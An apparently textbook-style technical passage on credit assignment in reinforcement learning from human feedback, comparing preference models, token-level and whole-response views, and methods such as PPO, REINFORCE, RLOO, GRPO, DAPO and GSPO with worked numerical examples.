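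The researchers measured each model's prediction error as the average negative log-probability of people's answers, for which guessing gives 0.69. The error was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, roughly equivalent to giving a person's actual answer a probability of 54 percent and 57 percent. The regret model predicted better, but neither predicted individual answers well. The difference mattered more when the researchers used the preferences to learn a reward. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with between about 18 and 90. The researchers had even collected some of the clips to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

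Knox and colleagues also prove that preferences based on partial return can lack information that the learner needs. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking, but it would not be if the win were 9 instead of 11. In both cases, a person who always prefers the clip with the higher reward ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, so the learner cannot determine from any number of such comparisons whether to take the risk. It can from comparisons based on regret, because they depend on whether the decision was good on average.

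But the regret model requires people to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and made the best route in the delivery game hard to see from most positions, so that the test would not be too favourable to regret. *SP3O* (2026) objects that raters would have to know or estimate the advantage of each action, and proposes a model between partial return and regret. People's judgements may also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training and interfaces that push people towards a chosen model, for example by showing them the regret of each clip while they compare clips.

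The choice of preference model also affects simulated feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs and labels them by regret, because labels based on the partial returns of clips do not match human judgments. Using whole runs makes credit assignment harder.

### Learning an advantage instead of a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, the network in Christiano and colleagues' method approximates each step's *optimal advantage*, the negative of that step's regret, rather than a reward. In the key and door example, leaving the key would score −1 and every other action 0. An agent could learn the right choice from this immediate score alone, much as it could from the rewards that RUDDER moves earlier in the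 run.

This may explain why methods that assume partial return work well even if people don't judge that way. With the exact optimal advantage as the reward, the best policies stay the same whatever the discount. Approximations cause problems because the best action in a state may score slightly above or below zero. If the best action scores 0.1 in every state, an agent that maximizes its total score can do better by walking in circles than by finishing the task. In 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that maximizing the total score performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action in each state. In 73 of those, whether it performed better or worse depended on whether a circular route had a positive or negative total, as they had predicted.

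Marklund and Van Roy construct a case of the opposite mistake, in which the agent learns the wrong goal because the algorithm assumes people judge by advantage when they actually judge by partial return.

### What the dispute means for language models

Knox and colleagues treat each language model response as a one-step clip. If the task ends with the response, partial return and regret predict the same preferences, because the two responses being compared start from the same prompt and no reward follows either one.

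The partial return and regret models differ when a conversation continues. Suppose a user asks for a good restaurant and the language model asks which city they are in. The question has little value in itself, but it leads to a better answer. If people judge only the immediate result, as partial return assumes, training on one response at a time leaves out this benefit. Training this way amounts to setting the discount to 0 in a task with several steps, a choice Knox and colleagues call unexplained. If people judge by regret, they have already taken the rest of the conversation into account, and choosing the response with the highest score is correct. The training code is the same in both cases. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes regret an explicit part of the training objective.

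Neither interpretation gives credit to single tokens. Knox and colleagues describe the choice of a response as one action, which InstructGPT's training breaks into a sequence of token choices to make it manageable. The person does not intervene between tokens. People compare whole responses, whereas in Atari they compared clips from the middle of games, which helped to locate credit. Unless people also label parts of the text, the rewards of single tokens remain undetermined.

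## How writing a response differs from acting in an environment

PPO needs a state, an action and a reward at every step, but people judge only whole responses. RLHF therefore uses the *token-level view*, which treats each token as an action and the text before it as the state.

### The token-level decision process

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the process exactly. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₀, y₁ and so on, the state and the action at step t are

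$$s_t = (x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t$$

The first state is the prompt alone. Each later state is the previous one with the new token added at the end. The run ends when the model produces an end-of-text token. Training software also sets a maximum length so that every run ends.

Writing a response can be modeled as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything relevant to what follows. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the latest token alone would not be enough. For example, "brown" could be followed by "fox" or "rice", depending on the earlier text.

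Value and advantage keep their usual meanings, with the value of a prefix averaged over all the ways the model might finish the response.

### Where the reward goes

The usual reward for token t is

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[y_t = \text{end}]\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each token's reward is the sum of the reward model's score, which applies only at the end-of-text token, and that token's share of the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) already used one reward for an entire summary while treating each token as a time step. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of that work, one logged response received 4.50 from the reward model at the last token and only KL terms at all the others.

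That reproduction set β to 0.05. A token that training has made ten times as likely gets a reward of about −0.12, and one whose probability has halved gets about +0.03. If the logarithm of the probability ratio averages 0.02 over a 300-token response that scores 4.50, the penalties add up to 0.3, so the return is 4.2 from the first token and about 4.5 from the last. The small differences between tokens come entirely from the KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting model, not quality.

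The penalty also grows with length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that this could stop a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning, and adds a reward for longer responses.

A reward model can output a number after every token, but if training adjusted its output only at the last token, the earlier numbers are not valid scores for the text so far, so they are not a reliable basis for assigning credit. The reward model in the summarisation reproduction was trained this way. In one example, its numbers ran from −7.04 near the start of the response to 0.65 at the end-of-text token. A response that never reaches the end-of-text token has no valid score, and the software gives it −1.

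In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) see a contradiction in combining a reward model that learns to judge a response as a single choice with PPO, which learns values and makes updates token by token.

### CartPole, Atari and chess

A table in Lambert's textbook compares RLHF with standard reinforcement learning, listing RLHF's pretrained policy, learned reward, single score per response and usual lack of a discount. Lambert says that RLHF typically has no state transitions, because the table treats the whole response as the action and the response does not determine the next prompt. If each token is treated as an action, there are transitions, but they only lengthen the text.

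Standard environments also differ from one another, so the table below compares writing with three of them.

| | Writing a response | CartPole | Typical Atari game | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | Adds a token to the text | Follows physics unknown to the agent | Follows a program unknown to the agent | Follows known rules |
| Outside events during a run | None | None in the basic version | Random ones in some test setups | The opponent's moves |
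| Different routes to one state | No | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Restart midway | Feed in the prefix | Set the simulator's state | Load a saved state | Set up the position |
| Starting point | Many different prompts | Pole nearly upright | Start of the game | One position |
| Starting policy | Pretrained model | Usually random | Usually random | Random, or trained on expert games |
| Main reward | Learned score at the end | 1 per step | Points during play | Result at the end |
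| Discount | Usually none | Usual | Usual | Usually none |

Writing a response is unusual in its combination of features. No single row of the table separates it from all three of the others as sharply as one might expect from a comparison with "standard reinforcement learning". Chess also has a late reward, and the basic version of CartPole also has no outside events.

### Known transitions and no outside events

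Adding a given token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix. CartPole is also deterministic in its basic form, and Lambert gives the equations that compute each new position from the previous one and the push. But the agent does not have those equations, whereas the effect of a token on the text is known in advance.

This makes the relation between credit and value very simple. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the advantage of any token before the last is

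$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *VinePPO* that a token's credit, or advantage, equals the change in value from adding it, because the language environment is deterministic. If responses that continue from a prefix score 2.0 on average, and those that continue after one more token score 2.6, that token's credit is +0.6. In an environment with random transitions, the change in value after one try also depends on where the action happened to lead, so only the average over many tries equals the advantage. When writing a response, one try is enough if both values are correct, but those values are hard to obtain.

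Nothing else happens between tokens either. *RL on Language under Single-step Settings*, an online essay, observes that all the randomness in this process comes from the policy. A fixed reward model also gives the same text the same score every time, unlike the nine rooms in the key and door example, which give random rewards.

It follows that the credit of all the tokens in a response has a fixed total. Adding up the advantages cancels every intermediate value and leaves

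$$\sum_t A(s_t, y_t) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

If responses to a prompt score 2 on average and one response scores 3, the advantages of its tokens add up to exactly +1. In the key and door example, the advantages of the agent's actions need not add up to the difference between the return and the value of the starting state. Suppose the agent takes the key, which has an advantage of +0.5, and the rooms give a total reward of −1.5. The return is −0.5, which is 1.0 below the value of the starting state, even though the agent's only meaningful choice was good. That difference combines +0.5 from taking the key with −1.5 from bad luck in the rooms.

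Chess has known rules, but a player's move doesn't determine the next position they face, because the opponent moves too. A player can make a sound move and still lose if the opponent finds an unexpectedly strong reply.

A tool call also makes a language model's next prefix depend on something the model did not write. For example, the model may write a search query, and a search engine then adds its results to the text. *ArCHer* (2024), a method for training models on tasks with several exchanges, describes a token-level process that runs across many messages, with rewards from an external environment after each one. But much work on reasoning uses a simpler setup. For example, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) assumes deterministic transitions, a fully visible state and a reward only for the outcome.

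### A state that contains the whole history

Unlike the critic whose input left out the key, a critic that reads prefixes always has the relevant token in its input, because a prefix includes every token written so far. It may still fail to learn that the token is important.

Two responses that differ in their third token remain different even if every later token is the same. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes states in such an environment as equivalent to sequences of actions. In chess, several orders of moves can reach the same position, and a critic can combine the results of all those games into one estimate. By contrast, a long prefix usually occurs in only one sampled response, so the critic can use evidence from other responses only by treating similar texts alike.

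Many different texts have nearly the same future. A response is likely to continue similarly and get a similar score whether it contains "a big house" or "a large house". The choice between "big" and "large" then deserves almost no credit. But the two words lead to different states, so a learning algorithm needs accurate values for both states to assign credit correctly.

The main benefit of hindsight credit assignment is that it ignores rewards in states that give no information about an earlier action. This benefit also disappears when the state includes the full history, because every later prefix contains every earlier token. The hindsight probability is therefore always 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for all others, and the method reduces to a form of the full-return estimate.

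In Atari, the problem is usually missing history. One frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the conventional remedy of giving the network several successive frames to approximate the true state.

Language models can also lose access to their earlier states and actions. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), a model acts in a simulated world with commands such as "pickup" and "toggle". To save space, the prompt includes only the two most recent state-action pairs. If the model picked up a key twenty steps ago and the current observation does not mention it, the prompt no longer shows that the model has it.

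### Restarting from a prefix

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, define *resetting* as returning to any state and running the policy from there. For a language model this means feeding in part of a text and letting the model continue. Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't assume this is possible and start every run from an initial state.

Restarting from a partial response helps with credit assignment because it holds the earlier tokens fixed. If two continuations of the same 100-token prefix score 3 and 1, the prefix cannot explain the difference. A training algorithm can also average the scores of several continuations to estimate the value of the prefix.

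Chang and colleagues used restarts differently. Their method picks a random point in a response from the existing preference data, has the current model continue from there, and trains the model on the result with PPO. Its responses beat those of ordinary PPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on a dialogue dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. The result shows that restarts are useful but does not isolate their effect on credit assignment, because starting from texts that people liked also exposes the model to good prefixes that it might rarely write itself.

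Simulators can restart from an intermediate state too. A CartPole program can do so by setting four numbers, and an Atari emulator can load a saved state. The limit is often in the software. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the standard interface of Gym, a widely used library of environments, resets only to the initial state. They also name Go and chess as games that allow restarts, which AlphaGo and AlphaZero used to search through possible continuations. A physical robot that has dropped a glass can't return to the moment before it fell. Restarting partway through a text requires no special machinery, although the model must process the prefix again or keep its stored computations.

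The restarted state is exact, but the policy that generates the response may differ from the one being trained. Han and Hu explain that laboratories often use one program to generate responses and another to train the model. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model parameters.

### Repeated prompts and a pretrained policy

Training can also restart from the prompt and collect many complete responses. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled eight responses to each mathematics question on every pass through their data. Because a score means little on its own, each response's score can be compared with a baseline, the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

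Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a running average of past results can estimate the value of that position. RLHF uses tens of thousands of prompts of varying difficulty and needs an estimate for each. Averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt provides one, but only for the start of the response. That average can't be used to tell whether the value rose or fell at token 50.

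Training also depends on the policy it starts with. A CartPole agent can begin with random pushes because it has only two actions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random policy would write a particular three-token sequence once in 125 trillion attempts on average. A pretrained model writes sensible text from the beginning, so nearly every response receives a score that training can use.

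Pretraining also limits how much credit most tokens can receive. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the model gives a token a probability of 0.99. The prefix's value is an average over the possible next tokens, and this token already has 99 percent of the weight, so its advantage can be at most 0.01 in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 can have an advantage close to 1. After "the United States of", the token "America" receives almost no credit, even in an excellent response. A token can receive a lot of credit only where the model was unsure or wrote something unlikely.

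Reinforcement learning outside language can also start from a good policy. AlphaGo's policy, for example, learned from expert moves before it improved through self-play. Gao and colleagues argue, however, that PPO's critic and clipping suit control tasks, where networks are randomly initialised and the dynamics may be random, and they question whether language models need a critic or clipping.

### One score and no discount

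RLHF, like chess, gives its only reward at the end. But the result of a chess game is exact, whereas a reward model's score is a prediction of what people would prefer. More accurate credit assignment makes a model better at earning that score, even where the prediction is wrong. For example, if the reward model overrates confident language, training with accurate credit assignment will reinforce confident phrases.

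A learned reward can arrive more than once, as the Atari experiments with short clips showed. The single score in RLHF results from the choice to compare finished responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually doesn't discount later rewards, which means the discount factor is 1. With a factor of 0.99, the score at the end of a 300-token response would count for only 5 percent of its value at the first token, although the first words may commit the model to an answer. Lambert adds that a factor of 1 helps the algorithm treat all the tokens as part of the same action.

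*Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) is an exception. It used a discount factor of 0.95 because this made training more stable by reducing the reward that reaches early tokens. With this factor, a reward 50 tokens away counts for about 8 percent of its full value.

Early tokens may not receive the full score even when the discount is 1. The reproduction of the summarisation work used no discount but set λ, the parameter of generalized advantage estimation, to 0.95. If the critic predicts the same value at every prefix, the score then reaches a token 50 steps before the end with a weight of 8 percent, the same weight the door's reward had at the key.

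### What remains uncertain after a token

Even if the environment adds no noise, a prefix has a value rather than a definite score because the model has not finished writing. It samples each later token according to its probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to many responses with different scores.

Suppose a model is solving a mathematics problem and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It first chooses method A or method B with equal probability, then does a calculation, which it gets right 90 percent of the time with method A and 30 percent of the time with method B. The value of the prompt is 0.6. Choosing method A raises the value to 0.9, and choosing method B lowers it to 0.3. The calculation then determines whether the score is 1 or 0.

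| Response | Credit for the method | Credit for the calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, correct | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Method A, wrong | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Method B, correct | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Method B, wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

In the second row, the response fails, but the choice of method still deserves positive credit. An algorithm that gives every token the same credit would discourage that choice when it learns from this response. Over many responses, these errors average out because method A succeeds more often.

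The uncertainty would disappear if the model always wrote its most likely token. Each prompt would then lead to a single response, every prefix of that response would have the final score as its value, and every token would have an advantage of zero.

The model's later choices add noise to estimates of how good an earlier choice was. If the model writes one response with each method, method B does better in 3 percent of pairs, and the two tie in 34 percent. In the key and door example, the worse choice did better 24 percent of the time because of the payments in the rooms. The agent could not affect those payments, but training can make a language model's calculations more reliable, which changes the correct credit for the choice of method. If the model learned to do both calculations perfectly, that choice would no longer affect the score and would deserve no credit.

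Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step changed the chance of a correct answer on competition mathematics problems. Most steps changed it little or not at all. In one response, a single step supplied the key idea, and every continuation after it reached the correct answer. These measurements concern whole steps and answers that a program can check, whereas a preference for a friendly tone may depend on many small word choices, each with only a slight effect on the score.

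## Treating the whole response as one action

A training algorithm can avoid dividing a score among tokens by treating the whole response as one action. The prompt is then the only state, the score is an immediate reward, and the next prompt starts a new task. Researchers call this a *contextual bandit* problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner sees a reward only for the response it gave, not for the others it could have given.

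### The argument for a single action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this whole-response view suits RLHF better than the token-level view because the reward model scores only complete responses, transitions are deterministic, and training starts from a model that already writes well. They expect a good starting model to keep the updates fairly stable, leaving little noise for a critic to remove.

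Cai (2025) adds in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that a response does not affect which prompt comes next, whereas in most reinforcement learning a good policy also has to steer towards states with high rewards.

The same argument applies to chess if a program's opponent always gives the same reply to the same sequence of moves. The program's own moves then determine the whole game, the only reward is the result, and each game starts from the usual position whatever happened in the last one. The program could treat its 40 moves in a game as a single action and give them all the same credit. If it loses because of a blunder on move 30, equal credit makes the other 39 moves less likely too. These errors average out over many games, but the program needs far more games than a program that can identify which moves were mistakes.

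Because transitions are deterministic, a model could choose its whole response in advance without losing anything, whereas a chess player facing an unpredictable opponent cannot choose 40 moves before the game. This makes it reasonable to call a response one action, but it doesn't make giving every token equal credit efficient. That efficiency depends on how many of the tokens were real choices, how many of those mattered, and how many responses the training program can sample. Equal credit is correct on average even when transitions are random, because the environment's terms drop out of the policy gradient either way.

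### Origins in machine translation

Machine translation researchers were already treating a whole output as one action before RLHF was applied to large language models. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) wanted a system to learn from a user's judgment of a single translation, which is easier to collect than a corrected translation. They took a system trained on European Parliament texts and taught it to re-rank its own candidate translations of news commentary. They simulated the user's judgments by scoring each translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation that the learner never saw. The system's score on test sentences rose from 0.2579 to 0.2705, a little under halfway to the 0.2854 of a system trained on reference translations of news commentary.

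In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) described their algorithms as one-state decision processes in which the action is the complete output. They also tried replacing scores with comparisons between two outputs, as RLHF later did when collecting human judgments. Learning from comparisons was the fastest method on both of their tasks, translation and finding noun phrases.

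*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) applied the method to neural networks. For each French sentence, the network sampled one English translation, received one simulated score and adjusted the probability of the whole translation accordingly. On a scale of 0 to 100, BLEU improved by 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. The network first needed ordinary training on existing translations, just as RLHF starts from a pretrained model.

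An algorithm that receives only one score per translation can still treat each word as an action. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) took this approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They calculated that a 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible translations, of which the algorithm tries one, and they warned that plain REINFORCE is very noisy with so many possible actions. They trained a critic to predict the final rating from each prefix, then weighted each word by the rating minus that prediction.

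### Equal credit for every token

A language model can only change the probability of a response by changing the probabilities of its tokens. Because the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the update for a single action is

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where R is the score of the response and b is the baseline. The same weight, R − b, appears in every term. The whole-response view therefore still gives credit to tokens, and gives them all the same amount.

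If a response scores 3 and the average for the prompt is 2, every token gets a weight of +1. This may look like too much credit, because the true advantages of all the tokens add up to only +1. But when b is the value of the prompt, each token's weight is the sum of all those advantages:

$$R - b \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{k<t} A_k}_{\text{earlier tokens}} \;+\; A_t \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k>t} A_k}_{\text{later tokens}}$$

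When the model samples token t, the advantages of the earlier tokens are already fixed, so they act like part of a baseline and have no effect on the average update. The advantages of later tokens average to zero, because an advantage is measured against the policy's own average. Only the token's own advantage, A_t, affects the average update, while the others add noise.

Generalized advantage estimation comes close to treating the whole response as one action when the discount γ and the parameter λ are both 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, each token's weight is then R − V(s_t), the same weight Nguyen and colleagues gave each word. Every token receives the full score R, and only the baseline V(s_t) changes from one prefix to the next. If the critic is accurate, subtracting this baseline removes the advantages of earlier tokens from the weight but leaves those of later tokens. The KL penalty adds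 another small difference, because the token-level return excludes the penalties on earlier tokens.

Cai also concludes that the two views have the same gradient when transitions are deterministic. One line of the derivation leaves out the average over prefixes, which still depend on the tokens the model sampled. The same conclusion follows from the sum of log-probabilities without that step.

### Canberra or Sydney

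Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" It writes "Canberra" or "Sydney" with equal probability, then ends with a period or an exclamation mark, also with equal probability. Canberra scores 1 and Sydney scores 0, whatever the punctuation. The baseline is the average score, 0.5.

One parameter controls the city and another the punctuation, both through the logistic function from the thermostat example. The slope of the log-probability is +0.5 for "Canberra" and the period, and −0.5 for "Sydney" and the exclamation mark. Each parameter changes by the slope times the weight.

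| Response | Weight on both tokens | Change to city parameter | Change to punctuation parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Canberra! | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sydney. | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sydney! | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Every response makes "Canberra" more likely by the same amount. The change to the punctuation parameter averages zero, so equal credit is not biased towards either punctuation mark, but it is noisy, with a variance of 0.0625 per response. An accurate critic would remove this noise by predicting a score of 1 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney", so that the score minus the prediction would be zero for either punctuation mark.

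The noise grows with the length of the response. Suppose that there are n irrelevant choices instead of one, and that a single parameter controls all the choices, including the city. The city still contributes +0.25 per response. After averaging over N responses, the irrelevant choices add noise with a standard deviation of

$$0.25\sqrt{n/N}$$

With 100 irrelevant choices and one response, the standard deviation is 2.5, ten times the signal, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction 46 percent of the time. That rate falls to about 16 percent with 100 responses and about 2 percent with 400. Doubling the number of irrelevant choices doubles the number of responses needed for the same precision, which is one reason equal credit works poorly in tasks with many turns. The example exaggerates the interference between tokens, because a language model has billions of parameters and different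 tokens affect them in different ways.

Predictable tokens add much less noise. When a token is a choice between two options, the variance of its contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. A choice between options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds only about a twenty-fifth as much variance as an even choice. If a response contains 300 irrelevant choices, the total variance is 18.75 when they are all even, but only about 1.3 when 290 are split 99 to 1 and the other ten are even. A strong starting policy makes more tokens predictable, which reduces the noise from giving every token equal credit.

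Ahmadian and colleagues measured how predictable the tokens are for a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000. After the first token of a response, the model assigned about 60 percent of the probability to the most likely next token and more than 90 percent to the top 16. The model was therefore choosing among far fewer than 32,000 tokens, but the next token was often still uncertain.

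### REINFORCE and PPO compared

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the whole-response view on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They used Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) for both tasks and Llama (7 billion) for the dialogues. In each comparison, all the reinforcement learning methods started from the same model and used the same reward model.

They first varied λ in PPO, using the Llama model. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each step down to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. So in this experiment, the bias from the critic's predictions hurt more than the reduction in noise helped. PPO's clipping had little effect. It applied less than 5 percent of the time on average, and removing it either made no difference or slightly improved the results.

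The researchers then compared PPO with three simpler methods. The token-level policy gradient uses the full return minus a learned baseline for each prefix, as PPO does when λ is 1, but without clipping. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and uses the average of all rewards so far in training as its baseline.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) also treats the response as one action, but it samples k responses to each prompt and compares each score with the average of the others:

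$$R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j$$

If four responses to a prompt score 3, 2, 2 and 1, subtracting the average of the other three scores from each gives weights of about +1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. Leaving out a response's own score keeps its baseline independent of the tokens in that response. If the baseline were the average over the whole training run, every response to a prompt with generally high scores might get positive credit, including the worst one.

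This comparison also locates some of the credit. With two responses, the update is

$$\frac{R_1-R_2}{2}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

If the responses begin with the same 20 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel, so they get no net credit. This makes sense because shared tokens cannot explain the difference in scores. From the first token that differs, every token in a response gets the same weight.

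The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's response to a reference response, in percent, on 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

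REINFORCE did slightly better than the token-level policy gradient in all three comparisons. If the test results for each method were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2 percentage points, so none of these gains is clear. But treating the response as one action did not appear to make the results worse.

The reason for the small difference is harder to determine because the methods also use different baselines. REINFORCE uses one running average for all prompts, while the token-level method uses a critic that predicts a value for each prefix. An inaccurate critic can add noise instead of removing it. The result may therefore mean that token-level credit is unnecessary, or that this critic wasn't accurate enough to provide it.

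PPO and the token-level policy gradient both treat each token as an action, so the much larger gap between them does not show that equal credit is better. They differ mainly in how far they rely on the critic. PPO may also have had poor settings. On the Llama dialogues its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. GPT-4 was judging which response was more helpful, and it is hard to give much help in so few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO. Ouyang and colleagues had already used PPO successfully to train InstructGPT, so the results are evidence against this particular setup more than against PPO in general.

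RLOO improves on REINFORCE by a larger and more consistent margin, between 3.5 and 9.7 points with two responses per prompt. Some of this gain may come from sampling more responses rather than the better baseline. Using four responses instead of two raised two of the three results but lowered the third.

These 2024 experiments used short responses, with GPT-4 standing in for human judges. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study whether the models learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The results support giving every token equal credit when a good starting model writes short answers, where a few dozen tokens share one score.

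### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) applies a similar comparison within PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a mathematics model. For each question, the model writes a group of G responses. The advantage of response i, which all its tokens share, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The mean includes the response's own score, which RLOO's baseline leaves out. This only multiplies the difference between each score and its baseline by (G − 1)/G, so with eight responses, the numerator is seven eighths of RLOO's weight.

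Dividing by the standard deviation makes a larger difference. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0. If four of eight responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the weights, to +1 and −1. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the weights triple, to about +2.65 for the correct response and −0.38 for each of the others. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. If all the responses get the same score, their advantages are all zero.

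The division can also magnify meaningless differences between scores from a reward model. Two responses with scores of 2.01 and 1.99 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as responses with scores of 3 and 1. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero but does not solve this problem unless the constant is large compared with the noise in the scores.

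GRPO needs no critic. Lambert notes that this saves the memory another large model would use, and that GRPO often samples many more responses per prompt than PPO because each response's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that a critic is difficult to train when only the last token has a reward.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's score from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO can therefore improve multi-step reasoning, but this before-and-after comparison does not test whether more precise credit assignment would have improved it further.

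### How the loss treats long responses

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, each token gets a weight of

$$\frac{\hat A_i}{G\,|y_i|}$$

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. All tokens in the same response still get equal credit, but tokens in different responses do not.

Suppose a group contains a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 400, with advantages of +1 and −1. Apart from the common factor 1/G, each token in the correct response gets +0.01 and each token in the wrong one gets −0.0025. If the two responses share their first 20 tokens, the credit for those tokens no longer cancels, and each shared token gets a net weight of +0.0075 even though the same opening led to both outcomes.

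Unlike the noise in the Canberra example, this effect does not average out. Suppose the model has started on a method that cannot work, and is equally likely to write 100 or 400 tokens before giving a wrong answer. Both versions have the same negative advantage, so without division by length, the updates to the choice between them would cancel on average. Dividing by length makes the penalty for choosing the short version four times as large as the penalty for choosing the long one, so training makes the long version more likely. Among correct responses, the effect favours short ones. The two effects balance if correctness is unrelated to length, but a model may be able to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong and write more in those cases.

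Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its weights are then the same as RLOO's, apart from clipping and a constant factor.

DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a *token-level loss*. "Token-level" describes how the loss is averaged, and all the tokens in a response still share one advantage. *SmartThinker* (2026), a method for shortening language models' reasoning, gives the formula for this kind of average, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In the example, every token in the correct response gets +1/500 and every token in the wrong one gets −1/500, so the credit for a shared opening cancels again. The longer response has four times the total weight because it has four times as many tokens.

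Length still has an effect under the token-level loss because the divisor depends on the lengths of the sampled responses. If each group has its own divisor, each token in a group of long responses gets less weight than each token in a group of short ones. A constant divisor avoids this, but the designer has to choose its size, and changing it has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

According to the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit to encourage exploration, filters out groups that provide no useful signal, and penalizes responses that are too long. The length penalty changes the reward, whereas the token-level loss changes how much each token contributes to the update.

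### Clipping whole responses

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits each token separately, based on the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Tokens start with equal credit, but after a few updates on the same batch, some may have reached the limit while others have not. This depends on how much each token's probability has changed, not on how much the token contributed to the score.

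Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) also treats the whole response as one action in this step. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* describes how GSPO calculates one ratio from the probability of the entire response, then clips the response as a unit. Without adjustment, this ratio would depend strongly on length. If each of 300 tokens became 1 percent more likely, the response would become about 20 times as likely. GSPO therefore takes the 300th root in this example, which brings the ratio back to 1.01.

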